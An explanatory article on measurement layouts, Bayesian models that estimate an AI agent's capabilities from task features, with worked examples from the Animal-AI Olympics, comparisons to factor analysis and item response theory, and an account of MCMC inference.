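# Measurement layouts: Bayesian models that infer an AI agent's capabilities from the features of its tasks

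## What problem does a measurement layout solve?

A measurement layout is a statistical model that estimates what an AI system can do, and up to what level of difficulty, from its successes and failures on tests. John Burden and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for agents, which are programs that perceive an environment and act in it. Researchers have since applied it to groups of agents in cooperative games and to language models. A layout is a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability formula at each step. The arrows lead from the properties of the test and the abilities of the system to a pass or a fail. Analysts can use the layout to predict results from known causes, but its main use is to infer abilities from results.

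Inferring an agent's capabilities from its results is hard because one result usually has several possible causes. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena watches a reward roll behind a wall and then fails to fetch it. It may steer badly and get stuck on the corner. It may have forgotten where the reward went before it set off. Or it may lack object permanence, the understanding that things go on existing when they are out of sight, and so have had no reason to look behind the wall. Other tests would help distinguish these causes. A bad navigator should also fail when the wall is transparent. A forgetful agent should succeed if the wait is short. An agent without object permanence should reach the reward behind a transparent wall but miss it behind an opaque one, however short the wait.

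Successes are ambiguous too. Kozzy Voudouris gives the example of a cat, described by George Romanes in 1892, that opened a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch with a paw. The cat may have understood the latch, copied people, or found the movements by trial and error. A cat that understands latches should be able to open a slightly different door, which a cat that learned by trial and error probably could not. Similarly, several language models correctly inferred that a person would expect chocolate in an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", but models then gave the same answer about a transparent bag, where the popcorn was visible.

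### What a score leaves out

The usual summary of test results is an average, which depends on the choice of tests as much as on the agent. Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022), in *Not a Number*, imagine an agent that reaches a reward in half of 100 trials. If the agent also passes 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of it, its score rises to about 95%, but its ability to find its way around has not changed.

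Systems with equal averages can also behave quite differently. The same paper compares two self-driving cars with similar success rates over many trips. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. Anyone deciding where to deploy them would want to know which is which, because a forecast of clear weather predicts better driving from only the first car.

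Scores by task category are of limited help. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that scores 30% in one domain and 80% in another. The system may be better at the second domain, or the second domain may simply contain easier questions. In the hidden reward example, a category called "object permanence" would consist of tests that also require steering and memory, so a low score would not show what went wrong. Category scores also don't predict performance on tasks that are harder than those in the category or that combine several categories.

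*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the high jump. An athlete's 85% success rate is little use unless we know how high the bars were. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any height, including heights the athlete has never tried.

### Capabilities, demands and the curve between them

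Measurement layouts apply the logic of the high jump to AI agents. An *instance* is one concrete test item, such as one arena with the reward in a given place. A *task feature* is a measurable property of an instance, such as the reward's distance, size or colour. A *demand* is a task feature that makes the instance harder for an agent that lacks the matching ability. Distance is a demand on navigation, but colour usually isn't a demand on any ability. A *capability* is the agent's hidden level of the matching ability, in the same units as the demand, so a navigation capability is a distance just as a jumping capability is a height.

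Real agents do not succeed at everything below their level and fail at everything above it. The layout therefore turns the gap between capability and demand into a probability with the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − demand))

The chance of success is 50% when the agent's capability equals the task's demand, 88% when capability is two units above demand, and 12% when it is two units below.

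Nobody can observe the capability, so the analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the values it might have, and revises it as results come in. The revised distribution is the *posterior*. For example, if an agent's capability is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the formula gives it a 73% chance of passing an instance with a demand of 2 if it is at level 3, and a 27% chance if it is at level 1. After the agent passes one such instance, the probability that it is at level 3 is 73%, and a second pass at the same demand raises this to 88%. Actual layouts spread the prior over a continuous range and estimate several capabilities together. Prunty and colleagues note that when the tests carry little information about one of them, its posterior stays wide, so the analyst can see that the estimate is weak, which an average score alone would not show.

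A task with a hidden reward makes several demands on the agent at once, so a single failure could lower the estimate of any of the matching capabilities. The analyst separates these capabilities by comparing task instances that combine the demands in different proportions, which researchers call triangulation.

### Why not use the psychologists' existing tools?

Psychologists have long inferred hidden abilities from test results, and *factor analysis* is one of their two standard tools for doing so. It starts from a table with a row for each test taker and a column for each test. If people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others, the analyst posits a common ability, or factor, behind those tests. This evidence comes entirely from differences between test takers, so factor analysis can't be used on a single agent, whose one row of results contains no correlations.

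Even with many rows of data, the factors describe whatever varies among the particular systems tested. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted factor models to language models' results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that appeared to represent model size. Larger models tend to do better on all kinds of tasks, so the correlations mainly reflect size. This gives little help to somebody who wants to know whether a particular model can follow a long chain of instructions.

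*Item response theory* (IRT), which testing organisations use to score large examinations, is more closely related to measurement layouts. It places test takers and test items on one scale and uses the same logistic curve to relate ability to difficulty. But IRT estimates difficulties and abilities together from the responses, so an item counts as difficult if test takers tend to fail it. In a layout, Tešić and colleagues point out, the demand is something the analyst observes, such as a distance that can be measured before any agent tries the task.

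According to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), IRT has two limitations. It cannot predict performance on an item that was absent when the analyst fitted the IRT model, and its parameters depend on the population of test takers. For example, a common convention, which *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) follows, sets the average ability of the included AI models to zero, so each model's ability is measured relative to the others. The research organisation Epoch AI uses IRT for its index of AI capabilities, as its *Methodology* sets out, and refits the index as results arrive. According to its *FAQ*, a model's value may then shift slightly even if that model's own data have not changed.

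This is probably less damaging than it sounds, because moving the zero point moves abilities and difficulties together, and predictions depend only on the gap between them. Under its assumptions, IRT is designed to give comparable estimates for people who answered different questions, and *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) counts this among its attractions. The Rasch model, the simplest IRT model, in which items differ only in difficulty, supports a stricter standard. *Child development with the D-score* lays out this standard for measuring young children, and it says that an item's difficulty must not depend on which people the analyst used to calibrate it. There is some evidence of stability for language models as well. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematical items from the answers of 35 models, then added five models and estimated again. The order of the items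 barely changed (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.995, where 1 means an identical order). Adding five models to 35 is a mild test, and a rank correlation would miss a stretching of the scale, but the result counts against the idea that IRT estimates change greatly whenever a new test-taker is added.

The stronger reasons not to use IRT arise when there is only one agent or the task is new. If only one agent has taken the test, each item has a single pass or fail, and the data can't distinguish a hard item from a weak agent. If a task is new, its difficulty is unknown until many test takers have tried it. A layout can make predictions in both situations because it derives difficulty from the task's features.

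A measurement layout uses the analyst's knowledge of the task in place of information from a population of agents, so it can do without a population only to the extent that the analyst's assumptions are good. The analyst must decide which features matter, which capability each one tests and how the capabilities combine. One agent's results cannot settle some of these decisions. Prunty and colleagues explain that with a single agent their model cannot tell whether differences in success arise because one dimension carries more weight or because the agent is more capable on it. They therefore fix the weights in advance, though data from many agents could in principle determine them.

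The other requirement is a large and varied set of instances. If every distant reward is also small, testing can't show whether the agent has trouble with distance or with size. Tests designed without this in mind often have such gaps. When Burnell and colleagues examined 99 simple reward-fetching tasks from an existing competition, they found most of the rewards at distances between 20 and 35, and none between 5 and 10 or between 45 and 50. Distance also correlated strongly with whether the reward was in front of the agent or behind it.

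### From animals and infants to AI agents

Psychologists have long studied single subjects intensively, testing each one under many controlled conditions. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends this approach against the modern preference for large samples. Hermann Ebbinghaus worked out his law of forgetting by running a vast number of trials on himself, and Gustav Fechner used much the same method to study the relation between physical stimuli and sensation. Vision scientists still publish measurements from as few as two or three observers. They usually measure a threshold, the strength of stimulus at which one observer reaches a set level of performance, often midway between the worst and the best possible. A capability in a measurement layout is very nearly the same thing, the demand at which one agent succeeds half the time.

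Researchers who study animal minds have the same habit, partly because a laboratory may have only a handful of apes. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* describes each animal in this tradition as its own experiment, and testing a second animal as a replication. Animals and infants also cannot explain what they were thinking, so experimenters vary the test until the rival explanations predict different behaviour, as with the transparent wall. The Cambridge group applied this approach to AI with Animal-AI, a simulated arena whose tests draw on research with animals and with children too young to speak. A 2019 competition in that arena produced task-by-task results for many agents.

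*Not a Number* was the first attempt to analyse those results by task feature. For each of the 99 tasks, Burnell and colleagues recorded the reward's size, distance, colour and position. For each of the 68 competing agents, they then drew a grid of distance against size and coloured each cell by the agent's success rate. Two agents, Juohmaru and Sparklemotion, had similar overall success rates, but Juohmaru did well when rewards were large and close, while Sparklemotion's grid showed hardly any pattern. Sparklemotion's success did vary with the reward's position. It could often fetch a reward on its left but mostly missed those on its right, which is a bias rather than a lack of ability.

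The features also improved prediction. The team set aside a quarter of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Predictions based only on each agent's average success rate were wrong 33.6% of the time. A model that used the agent's identity and three features (size, distance, and whether the reward lay in front or behind) was wrong 20.6% of the time. Mean squared error, which accounts for each prediction's confidence, fell less, from 0.176 to 0.154, so the improvement was more modest than the error rates suggest.

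Burnell and colleagues acknowledged that the grids had limits. Each grid shows only two features, so separate grids can miss an interaction among three, such as rain that causes trouble only in fog and heavy traffic. A grid also shows only performance, such as an agent failing when rewards are small and distant, and not whether the agent could not see the rewards or could not reach them. The following year, Burden and colleagues addressed that question with the first measurement layouts. They modeled eyesight and navigation as separate hidden levels, specified how reward size and distance affect the demands on each, and estimated both levels from the same set of tasks.

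## How does a layout turn task features into a chance of success?

The high-jump curve relates one capability to one demand. Fetching a reward takes at least two capabilities, because the agent has to see the reward and then reach it, and its habits may also affect the result. A layout therefore contains one curve for each part of the task, a rule for combining the curves, and an allowance for what the task features don't explain.

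### The parts of the graph

An agent's *cognitive profile* is the set of hidden quantities that describe it. Most of these are capabilities. The profile may also include a *bias*, a preference that affects performance even though the task does not call for it, such as a habit of turning right. The last quantity is the *noise level*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the layout gives to successes and failures that its task features do not explain.

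The profile stays the same across instances while the task features change, so results on different instances are evidence about the same capabilities. For example, failing to reach a distant reward and reaching a nearby one are both evidence about a single navigation capability.

A layout represents these quantities as points, or nodes, joined by arrows that never loop back to where they started (a directed acyclic graph). The root nodes, which have no arrows leading into them, are the task features and the entries of the profile. Each profile entry has a prior. Arrows lead from the roots to intermediate nodes. Most of these are *intermediate performances*, each the chance that the agent manages one part of the task, such as seeing the reward. Nobody observes these chances, because the test records only whether the agent got the reward. That result is the graph's only leaf, meaning a node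 with no arrows leading out, so all the evidence about the hidden quantities comes through it.

A *linking function* is a formula that computes one node from the nodes feeding into it. Tešić and colleagues write that analysts develop these formulas from expertise about the task and borrow from psychologists' models of cognition. Together, the linking functions give the probability that the agent passes each instance, and the layout models the result as a coin toss with that probability. Once the profile and the features are fixed, the layout treats the results as independent. This assumption suits an agent that has finished training, but it would fit badly if the agent were learning from each test.

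### Linking functions

The most common linking function is the same logistic curve, σ, which gives the chance of succeeding at one part of a task as σ(capability − demand). The difference between capability and demand is called the *margin*. The analyst has to code each feature so that a higher number means a harder instance. For example, large rewards are easier to see than small ones, so the Animal-AI layout reverses the sign of reward size.

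The curve always rises with capability and falls with demand. Tešić and colleagues contrast this with an *assessor*, a separate model trained to predict an AI system's results, often without representing capability. An assessor may learn that a system passes at low and high demand but fails in between, which Tešić and colleagues consider an unrealistic pattern for a capability. Ruling out such patterns makes a layout easier to interpret. But if an agent really does fail only at medium demand, perhaps because of a gap in its training, the layout cannot represent this, and the failures will distort the capability estimate or raise the noise level.

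Some features are simply present or absent. An arena either contains lava or doesn't, and there is no sensible margin to compute. For these features Burden and colleagues make the capability itself a probability, *a*, and set a variable *b* to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent:

chance of managing this part = 1 − (1 − a) × b

An agent with a lava capability of 0.3 has a 30% chance of coping when a task contains lava. When there is none, the formula gives 1, so lava has no effect on the prediction.

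The analyst must then decide how to combine the chances of meeting each demand. Suppose a task makes two demands, and the agent is two units above one and two units below the other. Its chances of meeting them are 88% and 12%. If the agent needs both abilities and neither can make up for the other, the capabilities are *non-compensatory*, and analysts usually multiply the two chances, which gives about 10%. Improving the stronger ability can never raise the product above 12%, which seems right for an agent that steers perfectly but cannot see where the reward is.

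If one ability can make up for the other, the analyst can add the margins before applying the curve. Here +2 and −2 cancel, so the chance of success is 50%. Raising the stronger margin from 2 to 5 increases the chance to 95%, even though the weaker margin is still −2. Prunty and colleagues, who fitted layouts to language models, give planning as an example, since a person who forgets appointments can get by with a well-kept plan. They contrast this with driving, where excellent spatial reasoning won't help somebody who has never learned to work the controls.

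Many tasks probably lie somewhere between these cases. Burden and colleagues suggest a *generalised mean* for such tasks. For two chances *a* and *b* it is

((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p)

and the analyst chooses the number *p*. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, 50% in the example. As *p* becomes very negative the result approaches the smaller chance, 12%, and as *p* becomes very large it approaches the larger one, 88%. There is also a practical reason to use it. PyMC, the software library in which Burden and colleagues built their layouts, needs formulas with a well-defined slope everywhere, and a plain minimum has a corner at the point where the two chances are equal. A generalised mean gets close to the minimum without the corner.

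The product, about 10%, is outside this scale. It is lower than the smaller of the two chances because the agent can fail each part of the task separately. This matters more as the number of parts grows. An agent with a 90% chance on each of five parts has a 59% chance of succeeding on all of them, so a layout that multiplies many parts must estimate a very high chance on each to account for an agent that usually succeeds.

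Prunty and colleagues avoid this by averaging over whatever demands an item makes, so that items with two demands and items with eight remain comparable. Their formula works on margins, leaves out any capability the item does not require, and has a setting τ that controls how far the weakest ability dominates:

combined margin = α − (1/τ) × log(average of e^(−τ × margin))

The number α is a baseline added to every item. When τ is close to 0, the formula gives the plain average of the margins, and as τ grows, it approaches the smallest margin. With τ = 1 and no baseline, the chance of success in the example is 21%. In that case the formula is identical to the harmonic mean of the separate chances, which is the generalised mean with *p* = −1, so this rule overlaps with the one Burden and colleagues suggested.

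Prunty and colleagues used τ = 1. They tried five values on 20 simulated agents with known capabilities and measured how well the estimates correlated with the true levels. With τ = 0, the correlation averaged 0.79 over eight capabilities, and the lowest was 0.61. With τ = 1, these figures rose to 0.84 and 0.76. With τ = 2, the average rose slightly again, but the lowest fell to 0.72. Each run used the same rule to generate the results and to infer capabilities from them, so the test shows which rule makes capabilities easiest to recover if that rule is true. As Prunty and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show whether abilities combine this way when a language model does real tasks.

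One capability may also depend on another. For example, the layout for object permanence multiplies the chance of tracking a hidden object by the chance of remembering it. The analyst can instead feed one part's performance into the margin of the next.

A bias enters inside the curve, next to the capability it affects:

chance = σ(capability − demand + bias effect)

This puts the bias in the same units as the demand. If the demand is distance, a right-hand bias of 1 has the same effect as moving a reward on the right one unit closer and a reward on the left one unit further away.

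Noise comes last. The layout takes a weighted average of the chance that the features imply and a constant, ν (the Greek letter nu), which is the same for every instance:

final chance = (1 − noise level) × chance from features + noise level × ν

At a noise level of 0 the features fully determine the prediction, and at 1 they have no influence, so every instance gets the same chance of success.

### The Animal-AI Olympics layout

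Burden and colleagues first applied these formulas to the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics competition. They used only the simpler tasks, which an agent could solve by heading for the reward. The layout has four task features, two capabilities, one bias and a noise level, all listed in the table as they appear in the 2023 version of the paper.

| Quantity | Kind | Possible values | Prior or formula |
|---|---|---|---|
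| Distance | Task feature | 0 to 5.3 | Measured |
| Size demand | Task feature | 0 to 1.9 (higher means a smaller reward) | Measured |
| Behind | Task feature | 0 in front, 0.5 to the left or right, 1 behind | Measured |
| Side | Task feature | −1 left, 0 centred, 1 right | Measured |
| Navigation ability | Capability | 0 to 5.3 | All values equally likely |
| Visual ability | Capability | 0 to 1.9 | All values equally likely |
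| Right-left bias | Bias | Any number | Normal distribution, mean 0, standard deviation 1 |
| Noise level | Noise | 0 to 1 | All values equally likely |
| Side effect | Intermediate | Any number | Bias × side |
| Navigation performance | Intermediate | 0 to 1 | σ(navigation ability − distance × (1 + behind/2) + side effect) |
| Visual performance | Intermediate | 0 to 1 | σ(visual ability − size demand) |
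| Result | Observed | Pass or fail | Pass with chance (1 − noise level) × navigation performance × visual performance + noise level × ν |

The navigation demand depends on the reward's distance and direction. It equals the distance if the reward is straight ahead, 1.25 times the distance if the reward is off to one side, and 1.5 times if it is behind the agent, since the agent must turn round before it can approach. The bias affects only navigation, on the assumption that a habit of turning right changes where an agent goes but not what it can see.

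The constant ν is one minus the agent's average success rate. For an agent that passes 54% of instances, then, ν is 0.46.

The priors contain very little information about any particular agent. Before the results come in, every navigation ability from 0 to 5.3 is equally likely, and so is every visual ability from 0 to 1.9. The prior for bias is the most informative of the four. It puts about 95% of the probability between −2 and 2, so inferring a bias equivalent to more than two units of distance would take strong evidence.

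Setting the range of each ability by the range of its task feature gives the ability clear units, but the direction factor can push a task's demand above the maximum ability. A reward four units behind the agent has a demand of 6, while navigation ability stops at 5.3. Even an agent with the highest possible ability and no bias would have only a 33% chance of navigating to that reward. If real agents do better than that, the layout cannot represent their performance.

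The layout also has no arrow from distance to visual performance, although a distant reward looks smaller than a near one. If an agent misses distant rewards because it can't make them out, the layout will underestimate its navigation ability. Adding the arrow would be easy, but distance would then affect both visual and navigation performance, and the analyst would need more varied instances to tell the two abilities apart.

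### Two predictions for one agent

Juohmaru, the agent whose success fell as rewards became smaller and more distant, passed 54% of these tasks. Burden and colleagues fitted the layout to its results and estimated its navigation ability at 2.50, its visual ability at 0.92 and its noise level at 0.26. These are posterior means, the averages of the possible values weighted by their probability given the results.

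The first example is a fairly easy instance, with the reward centred in front of the agent at distance 1 and a size demand of 0.5. Because the reward is centred, the side effect is zero.

navigation performance = σ(2.50 − 1) = 0.82

visual performance = σ(0.92 − 0.5) = 0.60

chance from features = 0.82 × 0.60 = 0.49

final chance = 0.74 × 0.49 + 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.48

If we move the reward to distance 4 directly behind the agent and shrink it until the size demand is 1.5, the navigation demand becomes 4 × 1.5 = 6.

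navigation performance = σ(2.50 − 6) = 0.03

visual performance = σ(0.92 − 1.5) = 0.36

chance from features = 0.03 × 0.36 = 0.01

final chance = 0.74 × 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.46 = 0.13

Juohmaru's average would give both instances a 54% chance of success, but the layout gives them different chances and shows the reason. In the hard instance, distance is a much bigger obstacle than size, so a larger reward in the same place would hardly help. Nearly all of that instance's 13% chance comes from the noise term, which adds 0.12 to every prediction for this agent.

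When the reward is to one side, the agent's bias affects its navigation performance. Juohmaru has a slight rightward bias of 0.14. At distance 1, a reward on either side has a navigation demand of 1.25, and Juohmaru's navigation performance is 0.80 if the reward is on the right and 0.75 if it is on the left.

These calculations are approximate because they treat the average of each quantity as its known value. Juohmaru's navigation ability has a standard deviation of 1.08, not much narrower than the prior's 1.53. A full prediction works out the chance of success for every plausible profile and averages the results. Because the curve bends, this average differs from the chance at the average profile. Suppose Juohmaru's navigation ability were equally likely to be 1.42 or 3.58, one standard deviation either side of the mean. Its average navigation performance on the easy instance would be 0.77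 instead of 0.82, and the final chance would fall from 0.48 to 0.46. On the hard instance, the same averaging raises navigation performance from 0.03 to 0.05. Uncertainty about an ability generally moves predictions towards the middle.

The predicted chance of success on the easy instance still seems oddly low for an agent that passed more than half its tests. The same calculation gives only 0.61 even for a reward of the largest size at distance 0. Much of the reason is the curve's fixed slope, which keeps visual performance below 0.87 for any agent because the size scale is so short.

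### What a capability value means

In an example from Burden and colleagues, an agent with a navigation capability of 20 metres can reach about half of the rewards around that distance. This 50% chance applies only to navigation. If Juohmaru faces a reward straight ahead at distance 2.5 with a size demand of 0.92, both demands match its abilities exactly. It has a 50% chance of seeing the reward and a 50% chance of navigating to it, so its chance of doing both is 25%, which the noise term raises to about 30%.

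The units also limit which comparisons make sense. Juohmaru's navigation ability of 2.50 can be compared with another agent's navigation ability, but not with Juohmaru's visual ability of 0.92, because one is a distance and the other a size. The same caution applies to Prunty and colleagues' profiles of language models. Their demands come from written scales running from 0 to 5, each with its own descriptions, and the researchers do not assume that level 4 on working memory is as hard as level 4 on understanding other people's minds. Each step up a scale multiplies the difficulty by the same factor, about 2.7. Because their model includes a baseline α, a capability equal to the demand means a 50% chance of success only when α is zero.

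An agent's navigation capability has a value in metres, but nobody can see it. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities are dispositions, which are properties defined by what would happen under certain conditions. Their standard example is fragility. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is happening to it, because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Similarly, an agent has a navigation capability even while it stands still, and that capability covers rewards at distances where nobody has tested it.

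The philosophical literature that measurement layouts draw on sets three conditions for a disposition. The system and its circumstances must jointly cause the behaviour, the disposition must come in degrees, and it must be possible to compare two systems even if they have never faced the same circumstances. Measurement layouts meet the last two fairly directly, since a capability is a number and two agents can have navigation abilities in the same units after taking different tests. The causal condition is harder to meet. An arrow from distance to navigation performance represents the hypothesis that distance makes the task harder, but fitting the layout does not by itself establish this, because the agent may struggle with something that merely tends to accompany distance.

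For Voudouris and colleagues, measuring a capability means finding out how a system's probability of success changes with the circumstances while the system stays the same. They write this as p(v | π, θ), where v is the behaviour, π the relevant properties of the situation and θ the hidden properties of the system. A layout has the same form, with the task features as π and the cognitive profile as θ, and they cite Burden and colleagues among the methods for estimating this probability. In their arithmetic example, an analyst would vary the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the difficulty of the carrying, and record how often the system gets the right answer. The capability is the resulting relationship, or a figure taken from it, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still usually succeeds.

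A capability value in a layout is the difficulty at which the agent succeeds half the time. Because the slope is fixed, this value also determines the whole success curve. An agent with a navigation ability of 2.50, for example, is predicted to navigate successfully 73% of the time at distance 1.5 and 88% at distance 0.5. Two agents might both succeed half the time at 2.5, but one might decline gradually with distance while the other is almost perfect up to 2.4 and almost always fails beyond 2.6. The layout would give them much the same ability, although they would perform quite differently in practice.

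The dispositional account helps explain why a capability value should not depend on the mix of tests. Tešić and colleagues use the same point to argue against reading capabilities off an ordinary regression, because its coefficients can change with the distribution of test items even when the system stays the same. How well a layout avoids this problem depends on whether it includes the features that matter. Juohmaru's 2.50 comes from simple arenas, so it doesn't show how the agent would cope with ramps or a maze. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a mature theory of which features make problems hard for AI systems, and they regard finding out as the main scientific task.

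They also hope this kind of measurement can extend beyond the tested range, to tasks too dangerous to set or too hard for people to mark. They compare this to engineers estimating when a material will fail without breaking it. The comparison seems a little generous to present AI evaluation, because engineers have well-tested theories of how materials behave under stress. A layout's curve outside the tested range follows from the analyst's choice of the logistic formula, so its predictions there are only as good as that choice.

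Biases are harder to classify. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which show up as demands vary, from *propensities*, which show up as incentives vary, such as a tendency to give dishonest answers under social pressure. A preference for turning right is clearly not a capability, since a reward on the left is no harder to reach than one on the right, but it isn't obviously a response to an incentive either. They allow that there may be other kinds of disposition. A bias can be included in a layout without being classified, because the layout only needs a feature that changes the chance of success.

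### Building a layout

Burden and colleagues also set out a procedure for designing layouts for new tasks. The analyst starts with the demands and ties each one to a measurable property of the task instance. For example, the number of seconds the reward is out of sight measures the demand of remembering where it went. The analyst then gives each demand a matching capability and a linking function.

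The analyst next has to decide how the parts relate, including which demands matter only once the agent has met others and whether strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another. Burden and colleagues judged that it could not in their own environments, so they mostly combined the parts by multiplying. The analyst then looks for possible biases, meaning features that might affect the result even though the task does not require the agent to deal with them, and adds each to the margin of the capability it is likely to affect. A final formula combines everything into a chance of success.

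Voudouris and colleagues describe a similar sequence for measuring dispositions in general, but they make explicit two requirements that the layout procedure leaves implicit: specifying the system, and defining and measuring the features before testing it. The system must be specified because a language model on its own and the same model inside a product with safety filters and a search tool are different systems with different dispositions, so a profile of one may not describe the other.

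The Animal-AI layout only partly satisfies the second requirement. Measuring the rewards did not require the agents' results, but Burnell and colleagues had already found the same features useful in the same competition, so the choice of features was not entirely independent of the agents' performance. This is a minor fault in a demonstration, and using a new set of agents would remove it.

The procedure is iterative. Burden and colleagues advise that if the posteriors remain wide after fitting, either there are too few instances or the layout lacks an important capability or bias. But narrow posteriors don't show that the layout is complete. If a missing feature often accompanies an included one, the estimate can be wrong even though its posterior is narrow. A better check is to look for what the failures that the layout did not predict have in common.

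Burden and colleagues warn against borrowing too freely from human psychology, since AI systems may solve tasks in ways that no person would. So they describe what a task demands and make no claims about how the agent processes it. This works well for distance, which is the same for any agent that has to cross it. It is harder to do for a capability such as object permanence, because the analyst has to decide what makes one hidden object harder to keep track of than another, and most ideas about that come from experiments on children and animals.

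## How are capabilities inferred from one agent's results?

The formulas in a layout lead from a profile to a chance of success. To estimate an agent's capabilities, the analyst has to go the other way, from the results to the profiles that could have produced them. Tešić and colleagues refer to this as backward inference, and to prediction as forward inference. Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

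p(profile | results) = p(profile) × p(results | profile) / p(results)

The first term on the right is the prior. The second is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with that profile would get these results. The layout treats results as independent once the profile is fixed, so the likelihood is a product with one factor per instance, which is the chance of success for a pass and one minus that chance for a failure. Under Juohmaru's average profile, the chance of success was 0.48 on the easy instance above and 0.13 on the hard one. The likelihood of passing the first and failing the second is therefore 0.48 × 0.87 = 0.42.

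The denominator is the average likelihood over all possible profiles, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every profile and makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

### Triangulation by hand

A simplified version of the hidden reward example can be worked out on paper. Suppose navigation, memory and object permanence are each either present or absent, and each is present with prior probability 0.5. For each capability a task requires, the agent manages that part of the task with probability 0.9 if it has the capability and 0.1 if it doesn't. The probability that it succeeds at the whole task is the product of these probabilities.

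The agent fails a task that demands all three. Before this result, its average chance of managing the navigation part was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the same goes for memory. So:

chance of failing with object permanence = 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.775

chance of failing without it = 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.975

belief in object permanence = (0.5 × 0.775) / (0.5 × 0.775 + 0.5 × 0.975) = 0.44

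The belief that the agent has object permanence falls only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.44, because most agents would fail this task with or without that capability. The beliefs in navigation and memory also fall to 0.44, since the task depends on all three capabilities in the same way.

Now suppose that the agent has also passed a task that demands only navigation and another that demands only memory. Each pass raises the belief in the matching capability to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The average chance of managing the navigation part rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and so does the chance for memory. The same failure then gives:

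chance of failing with object permanence = 1 − 0.9 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.395

chance of failing without it = 1 − 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.933

belief in object permanence = (0.5 × 0.395) / (0.5 × 0.395 + 0.5 × 0.933) = 0.30

The two passes contain no direct evidence about object permanence, but they make the other explanations for the failure less likely. The failure still lowers the belief in navigation and in memory from 0.90 to 0.86 each. The order of the tests does not matter, because the likelihood is a product and its factors can be multiplied in any order.

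More tests help, but how much depends on which ones the analyst repeats:

| Results | Belief in object permanence |
|---|---|
| One failure on the combined task | 0.44 |
| Ten failures on the combined task | 0.35 |
| One navigation pass, one memory pass, one combined failure | 0.30 |
| Very many navigation and memory passes, one combined failure | 0.23 |
| Two of each of the three results | 0.10 |
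| Three of each of the three results | 0.03 |

Ten failures on the combined task are weaker evidence than one failure and two well-chosen passes. The ten failures almost rule out an agent with all three capabilities, but they don't show which one is missing. Extra passes on the simple tasks also stop helping after a while, since an agent with all three capabilities still fails the combined task 27% of the time. Repeating all three kinds of test quickly resolves most of the uncertainty. Each repetition has to be a different instance with the same demands, because an agent that always behaves the same way in the same arena will fail it again, and the calculation would wrongly count this as new evidence.

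### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

Three yes/no capabilities allow only eight profiles, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum of eight terms. A real layout lets each capability take any value in a range, which turns the sum into an integral:

p(results) = ∫ p(profile) × p(results | profile) d(profile)

For the Animal-AI Olympics layout, the likelihood is a product of 69 factors, one per instance, and each factor contains two logistic curves and a noise term. The integral needed to compute the posterior has no convenient exact solution. Hoffman and Gelman (2011) point out in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* that the same is true of most Bayesian models with several layers.

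An alternative is to try a grid of values, which is practical only when a layout has few hidden quantities. With 50 values for each of the four hidden quantities in the Animal-AI layout, the grid has 50⁴ or about 6 million profiles, which a computer can handle. The layout for object permanence has nine hidden quantities, so its grid would have about 2,000 trillion profiles. Nearly all of this computation would be wasted, because most profiles are very improbable after a few hundred results. The statistician Michael Betancourt explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2017) that the probability concentrates in a narrower region as the number of quantities grows, and an evenly spaced grid will probably miss it.

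### Drawing profiles from the posterior

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. A Markov chain is a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. Each step here is a complete profile, and the algorithm generates the steps so that, in the long run, the chain visits each region of profiles in proportion to its posterior probability. The average navigation ability over the chain estimates the posterior mean, and the proportion of profiles with a navigation ability above 3 estimates the probability that the agent's ability is above 3.

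The simplest version proposes a small random change to the current profile. If the new profile is more probable, the chain moves there. If it is half as probable, the chain moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. This requires only the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Both have the same denominator, p(results), so it cancels and the computer never has to compute the integral.

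Random changes explore slowly, though. Large ones usually land on improbable profiles, so the chain stays where it is, and small ones don't go far. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* uses the slope of the posterior to guide each move. Betancourt compares it to putting a satellite into orbit. The most probable profile is the planet, the slope is its gravity, and a random push at the start of each move keeps the satellite from crashing. The satellite can then travel far while staying in the region that holds most of the probability. Hoffman and Gelman estimate that the computation needed for an independent draw grows roughly as D² for random changes and D^(5/4) for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where D is the number of hidden quantities. Going from four quantities to nine would multiply the computation by about 5 for random changes and 2.8 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

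Each path still needs a suitable length. Short paths lose the advantage, and long ones loop back to the start. Hoffman and Gelman's *No-U-Turn Sampler*, which PyMC uses, sets the length automatically. It extends the path forwards or backwards at random, taking one step, then two, then four, and so on, until the path begins to double back. It then picks the next profile from the points along the path. It also tunes the step size during warm-up.

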